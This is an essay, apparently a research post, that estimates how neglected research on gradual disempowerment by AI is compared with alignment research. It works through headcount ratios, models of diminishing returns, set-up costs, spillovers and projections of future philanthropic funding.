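The ratio is most sensitive to the structural count. Plausible changes to that count move the ratio between 6 and 61, a factor of ten, while those to the alignment count move it between 18 and 67, a factor of less than four.

The two rows about missing alignment researchers come from a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The commenter noticed that McAleese's new estimates for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and suggested that the true current total might be 50% to 100% above his figure. Part of the increase arose because he used current staff figures for every past year. That part isn't evidence that he missed anyone in 2025, so the comment's upper figure is probably too high.

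If the list missed structural researchers at the same rate as alignment researchers, correcting both totals would leave the ratio at 30. The ratio would change only if researchers in one area were easier to overlook, which may well be true of structural risk.

Crediting work in adjacent fields could change the ratio more than anything in the table. If the invented 2,000 adjacent FTEs from the previous section were given a weight of 0.1, structural risk would have 215 effective FTEs and alignment only about twice as many. But alignment has adjacent fields too, such as research on making ordinary machine-learning systems reliable, so crediting only structural risk would repeat the boundary error in the opposite direction.

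## Judging what a small field implies for the value of more work

The value of one more researcher depends on how quickly the best opportunities run out as a field grows, so even an exact headcount wouldn't be enough to estimate it. People who use neglectedness to set priorities usually assume a particular curve for how returns diminish.

### From size to marginal value

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds a fourth factor to the usual three: personal fit, which is how well the work suits a particular person. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* writes the usual three as fractions that multiply together:

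good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

From left to right, the fractions are importance, tractability and neglectedness. The terms in between cancel, so the equation is true of any problem and proves nothing by itself. It becomes useful once somebody adds a claim about tractability. The usual claim is that every doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem, which means that progress grows with the logarithm of resources:

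progress = k × ln(R)

Here R is the field's resources and k is how tractable the problem is. The value of one more unit of resources is the slope of the curve, k/R. One more person therefore adds k/15 in a field of 15 and k/600 in a field of 600, so the smaller field gains 40 times as much. With the more careful estimates of the size ratio, which range from 14 to 30, the smaller field would gain 14 to 30 times as much.

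In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) defended this assumption for fields that contain many separate problems. Suppose a field has ten problems that take a month each, ten that take ten months each and ten that take a hundred months each. If people solve the easiest ones first, the three batches take 10, 100 and 1,000 months of work. Solving each batch does about the same amount of good, provided that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. Every tenfold increase in work then produces roughly the same amount of progress.

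Returns can diminish even if researchers don't know which problems are easy. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt works through a case in which they tackle all the problems at once, and finds that returns diminish somewhat more slowly. In one example, doubling the work already done divides the value of the next unit of work by 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic model.

Some evidence supports the law of logarithmic returns. American regulators have approved new drugs at a fairly steady pace while research spending has grown exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed the same law in 1978, after observing that first-rate scientific discoveries also arrive at a steady rate while resources multiply.

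But Cotton-Barratt warns that the law breaks down at the start of a field, and structural risk is a young field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that first-rate contributors are a good measure of progress, but a square root is a sensible alternative to test. The slope of k × √R is k / (2√R), so the smaller field's advantage falls to √40, or about 6.

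| How progress grows | Value of one more unit | Advantage of a field of 15 over a field of 600 | Relative importance or tractability at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm of resources | k / R | 40 | 1/40, or 2.5% |
| With the square root of resources | k / (2√R) | 6.3 | About 1/6, or 16% |
| In proportion to resources | k | 1 | No advantage to cancel |

The last column assumes the two problems are otherwise equal. Under the logarithm, an extra person would do as much good in alignment as in structural risk only if structural risk were a fortieth as important, a fortieth as tractable, or, for example, a quarter as important and a tenth as tractable. Under the square root, it would nearly be enough for structural risk to be half as important and a third as tractable. The bottom row describes problems such as clearing a heap of rubbish, where each extra worker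 removes about as much as the last.

Structural risk seems unlikely to be 40 times less tractable than alignment. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* takes as its baseline a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance, and few solvable problems are that hard. If alignment is at the baseline, a problem 40 times less tractable would need 40 doublings, or about a trillion times the resources. One doubling would solve 0.25% of it, well below the 1% that *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives for a problem where progress is slow.

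So if returns are logarithmic, an ordinary difference in tractability can't cancel the advantage. It can cancel the sixfold advantage quite easily. (The square-root curve already makes doubling a small field less productive than doubling a large one, so nobody should subtract that penalty a second time.)

Using staff numbers for R is also a shortcut, because R should include all the relevant work done so far. Hundreds of people were already working on alignment in 2022, whereas much of the dedicated work on structural risk is newer, so the ratio of accumulated work may be higher than 40. Counting work from other fields lowers the ratio. If economists and political scientists contribute the equivalent of 40 people, as in an earlier example, structural risk has the equivalent of 55 people and its advantage falls from 40 to 11.

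### Why the field is small

A field may be small because well-informed people considered it and chose other work. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* models a newcomer who can judge only part of a cause's importance and tractability, while other funders may know the rest. If those funders share the newcomer's values and act rationally, they move their money until every cause they fund offers the same return on additional money. The size of a funded cause then does not predict the value of adding to it, and the causes with no funding are the worst ones to support.

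Real funders are less informed and less consistent than the argument assumes, but it still has some force here. The main AI safety funders care about catastrophic risks, and *Gradual Disempowerment* has been available to them since early 2025. They give little money to work on this risk, which is some evidence that the work is a poor funding opportunity, or that they think it is.

The same post suggests looking for causes that are neglected for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do. Structural risk is neglected for at least two such reasons. It has no identifiable victim, and companies gain little reputation by studying it. The field's small size is therefore more encouraging than it would be if funders had investigated the work and rejected it.

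An estimate can also overstate the value of more work by defining the problem broadly when measuring importance and narrowly when measuring neglectedness. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a critique of back-of-the-envelope estimates that use importance, tractability and neglectedness, gives the example of better decisions by institutions. An estimator might easily measure importance by how much good saner governments would do, but neglectedness by how few people describe their job as "institutional decision-making". That count leaves out the many others who already make institutions saner.

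An estimate for gradual disempowerment is wrong in the same way if it treats the whole future of the economy, the state and culture as at stake but counts only 15 people as working on the problem. It should either count everyone who helps keep institutions answerable to people, or limit the stakes to what those 15 could plausibly affect.

Defining a problem more broadly can inflate its score even if nobody changes what they do. In one of the post's examples, a programme to vaccinate 100 people expands its goal to include 100,000 more in a war zone whom it can't reach. The problem's importance rises about 1,000-fold. If the estimator assumes that tractability never varies by more than 100-fold, the programme now looks at least ten times better, although it will vaccinate the same 100 people. Estimates of structural risk are vulnerable to this error because its boundaries are loosely defined.

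### Nobody knows what would work

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said that nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack those problems, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* treats such problems as exceptions to its rule. Structural risk may be another exception, since Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

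The best reply is that people can make progress on parts of the problem without a plan for the whole. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, wrote the list of 10-to-20-hour research projects. They include:

- finding indicators of human influence that governments could track, and working out how to act on them without simply encouraging people to improve the numbers
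- studying past shifts of power, such as the Meiji Restoration, company rule in India and the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy
- asking why property rights are stable and what might make them fail, instead of assuming that they will last
- simulating hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them
- building benchmarks that reward AI systems for working well with people

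Some work of this kind already exists. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in how people use language models and connects them to the larger process of disempowerment. It argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but the values in their output drift from those of people working without AI, important work could move away from human values even while people are still employed.

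These are mostly ways of understanding the problem, and Douglas says much of the eventual work will be building things and changing policy. He also thinks red tape to prevent gradual disempowerment is crucial in the short term but "basically doomed" in the long term. The list is therefore good evidence that a few more people could do useful work, but much weaker evidence that they would prevent the outcome. If today's projects could affect at most a tenth of the risk, importance should also fall to a tenth, which reduces the advantage from 40 to 4.

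### The field may be too small to achieve anything

Starting a field is difficult. *A cause can be too neglected* gives examples from animal welfare, such as baitfish and rodents fed to pet snakes. Nobody has built up the basic knowledge, everyone in a new organisation is a beginner, and supporters have to be persuaded to care about something they've never heard of. A donor to an established cause can give to an experienced group. One commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* looked into adapting to extreme heat as a cause and gave up because there was no organisation to fund.

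For some problems, a small amount of work achieves almost nothing until the rest is done. Another commenter pointed out that raising spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have made no appreciable difference, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. *Against neglectedness* makes a similar point about breakthroughs that bring benefits only once someone completes the last step.

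Some work on structural risk has little value until enough of it is in place. For example, an international agreement to keep people in charge of certain decisions may be worth little until most major powers have joined. But an indicator of AI's share of national income, or a good history of how the British aristocracy lost power, is useful by itself.

A minimum size also matters less to someone who can add many people at once. Suppose that structural risk makes no progress until it has 30 people, and that progress then grows with the logarithm as before. One more person in a field of 15 achieves nothing. But 45 more would bring it to 60, which is one doubling past the threshold, while the same 45 would take alignment from 600 to 645:

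ln(60/30) / ln(645/600) ≈ 0.693 / 0.072 ≈ 10

The larger investment still does about ten times as much good in structural risk, compared with 19 times without a threshold. A funder should therefore estimate the value of the whole sum it might spend, rather than the value of the first dollar.

*A cause can be too neglected* itself calls set-up costs a minor argument, because what people learn about a new cause can outweigh them. Part of the set-up work for structural risk is also already done. The field has a founding paper and a few small groups, and it can borrow methods from economics and political science. Douglas also offered written comments on the first ten one-page plans sent to him, which helps a little with the lack of mentors.

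### Aligned AI may solve the problem later

If AI becomes both very capable and obedient, people could ask it how to keep control of their institutions. Douglas lists this among the main objections to the original paper, along with the argument that humanity will have every incentive to solve the problem and so doesn't need extra help now.

He partly agrees. The hardest item on his list is a formal theory of how a civilisation and its members can stay aligned with each other. His best guess is that people will need aligned early versions of artificial general intelligence to work it out. That would make such theoretical work a poor use of scarce researchers today, unless the attempt helps them ask better questions later.

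Work that preserves people's ability to act is hard to postpone until AI can give advice, because people need enough influence to put the advice into practice and may have lost some of that influence by then. An AI system might write an excellent constitution that no government wants to adopt. An incentive to solve the problem isn't enough either, because competing firms and states can all see where a race leads and still have reasons to continue. Collecting data is also hard to postpone, since nobody can go back and run a survey that should have started in 2026.

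If there is a probability p that the problem solves itself, extra work is only 1 − p times as important. Someone who dismissed the field for this reason alone would have to put p at 97.5% to cancel an advantage of 40, or at 84% to cancel an advantage of 6.3. Putting it at 84% is a strong claim, but one that an optimist about AI could make.

### Alignment research may already reduce it

Gradual disempowerment can happen even with obedient AI, but alignment research could still help, for example by producing oversight methods that officials could also use. An AI system that cared about people's long-term interests might refuse to help disempower them.

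The main reply, from *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), is that an aligned system pursues human goals, but those may be the goals of the few people who control it. If the system is powerful enough to dominate everyone else, solving alignment could produce an extreme concentration of power, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much.

Some measures that help with misalignment may make structural risk worse. Douglas guesses that putting AI development into a single nationalised lab would reduce racing and so lower the risk of misalignment. But it might also make a coup more likely and leave citizens with less power over the state.

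Still, some benefit probably spills over, and a small spillover from a large field matters a lot. Suppose that 5% of alignment work also counts as work on structural risk. (The figure is invented.) Alignment's 600 people then add the equivalent of 30 to the 15, so one more dedicated person adds k/45. An extra alignment researcher adds k/600 to alignment and 5% of k/45 to structural risk. If both problems are equally important and tractable, the advantage becomes

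(1/45) / (1/600 + 0.05/45) = 8

A spillover of only 5% cuts the advantage from 40 to 8, so this objection is the most damaging of the four for its size. The real percentage would be worth estimating, perhaps by asking people who design oversight methods and people who study public administration to judge a sample of alignment papers together.

### Shortages of money, people and posts

Job seekers often complain that vacancies on supposedly neglected problems attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials, so the field looks full to them. Employers and career advisers answer that a good CV doesn't guarantee a good fit, since many roles need a lot of background knowledge and an unusual mix of skills. They add that small organisations can manage only a limited number of new staff. The job seekers reply that an organisation facing a real emergency would hire people who nearly fit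 and train them, as technology companies did when demand surged during the pandemic.

Both sides can be right, because a field can be short of several things:

- If it is short of money, good projects go unfunded and a donation helps immediately.
- If it is short of skilled people, posts stay empty and funders can't find anyone to run the projects they want.
- If it is short of posts, capable applicants go away disappointed, and the field needs founders and managers more than it needs another applicant.

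The difference matters a lot to someone choosing a career. Suppose that 200 people apply for one post and the winner is 10% better than the runner-up. By taking the job, the winner adds a tenth of a person's work to the field, so an advantage of 40 falls to 4. Even a less gifted researcher would add much more by starting a group and hiring three people who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated.

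Structural risk plausibly has a shortage of posts, because the three groups in the strict headcount are so small that they could hardly train 30 newcomers without stopping their own work. But there are also signs that the field is short of money and people. ACS had to raise money elsewhere to claim much of its grant, and Forethought advertised for outsiders to take on projects. Nobody has systematically asked these groups what they would do with another $500,000 or another three researchers.

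A commenter on *Against neglectedness* proposed treating money and talent as inputs that need each other:

effective resources = √money × √talent

If money quadruples and the number of skilled people stays the same, effective resources double, and each extra person adds twice as much to them as before. But under logarithmic returns, each unit of effective resources is then worth half as much, so the value of an extra person stays the same. On this model, a job seeker should look at how many people a field has, and a donor at how much money it has. With square-root returns, the same increase in money would make an extra person about 40% more valuable.

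Personal fit can outweigh all of this. *Against neglectedness* argues that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, so comparing pairings of a person with a cause makes more sense than comparing causes alone. An interpretability researcher who would be mediocre at political economy should probably stay in interpretability, whatever the ratio.

### How large the field will be later

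If more people are joining a field, an easy problem that nobody solves this year will probably be solved anyway, perhaps next year. An extra researcher who solves it now deserves credit only for getting the answer sooner. Cotton-Barratt points out that the value of research today therefore depends on how much work others will do later. Under logarithmic returns, a unit of work added now raises today's progress by k/R, but it raises progress at a later date by only k divided by the resources accumulated by then. If what matters is how much people understand when AI starts to replace them on a large scale, R should be the total accumulated by that date.

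The following table keeps 15 and 600 as rough stand-ins for the work accumulated so far.

| Growth before the work matters | Structural risk | Alignment | Advantage of structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither field grows | 15 | 600 | 40 |
| Both grow tenfold | 150 | 6,000 | 40 |
| Structural risk grows tenfold, alignment doubles | 150 | 1,200 | 8 |
| Structural risk doubles, alignment grows tenfold | 30 | 6,000 | 200 |

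If both fields grow tenfold, the advantage stays at 40, but an extra person today contributes a tenth as much to either. The other two rows show that a wrong guess about growth can matter as much as a wrong headcount.

Philanthropic funding could grow very quickly. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled how much new money might reach AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. In the base case, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly flat until 2035. He also cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential philanthropic spending on all causes.

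PierreChuzeville calls his model a scenario and not a forecast, and its results depend heavily on private valuations and on when the owners can sell. A one-percentage-point difference in the Anthropic founders' combined ownership changes the modeled annual funding by about $326 million, which is more than the $220 million the model uses for the whole field's funding in 2025.

If work on structural risk received even 1% of this $6.84 billion, it would have about $68 million a year, between 6 and 36 times the estimate for 2025. Today's donors would then be funding work that others could soon pay for many times over. But if almost all the new money went to alignment, structural risk would become more neglected by comparison.

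A field can have more money than it can use. In PierreChuzeville's model, the field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028. About $20 billion goes unspent between 2028 and 2032, and the field can't absorb the full annual amount until 2033. The 2028 limit may be too low, since the funders on Manifund's list already expected to give twice that, $1.85 billion, in 2026. But part of the gap may come from the model's narrower definition of AI safety, and giving money away doesn't show that the recipients can use it well.

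People who think a small field can use only so much money well point to the lack of experienced researchers, managers and grantmakers. Others say this limit applies mainly to research. They argue that film studios, advertising agencies and lobbyists already know how to spend large sums, so a campaign for AI legislation could use billions of dollars without waiting for more scientists to be trained.

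A campaign on structural risk would first need something specific to ask for. Douglas says that rules to slow gradual disempowerment depend on finding useful and feasible barriers, and that he isn't working on this, although it is the project he most wishes he could do. If large donors arrive in 2028, a few people who had spent the previous two years working out which rules to propose could influence how those donors spend sums far larger than the cost of that early work. The formula k/R leaves out this influence, so it may undervalue early work even when it correctly predicts that the field will soon be crowded.
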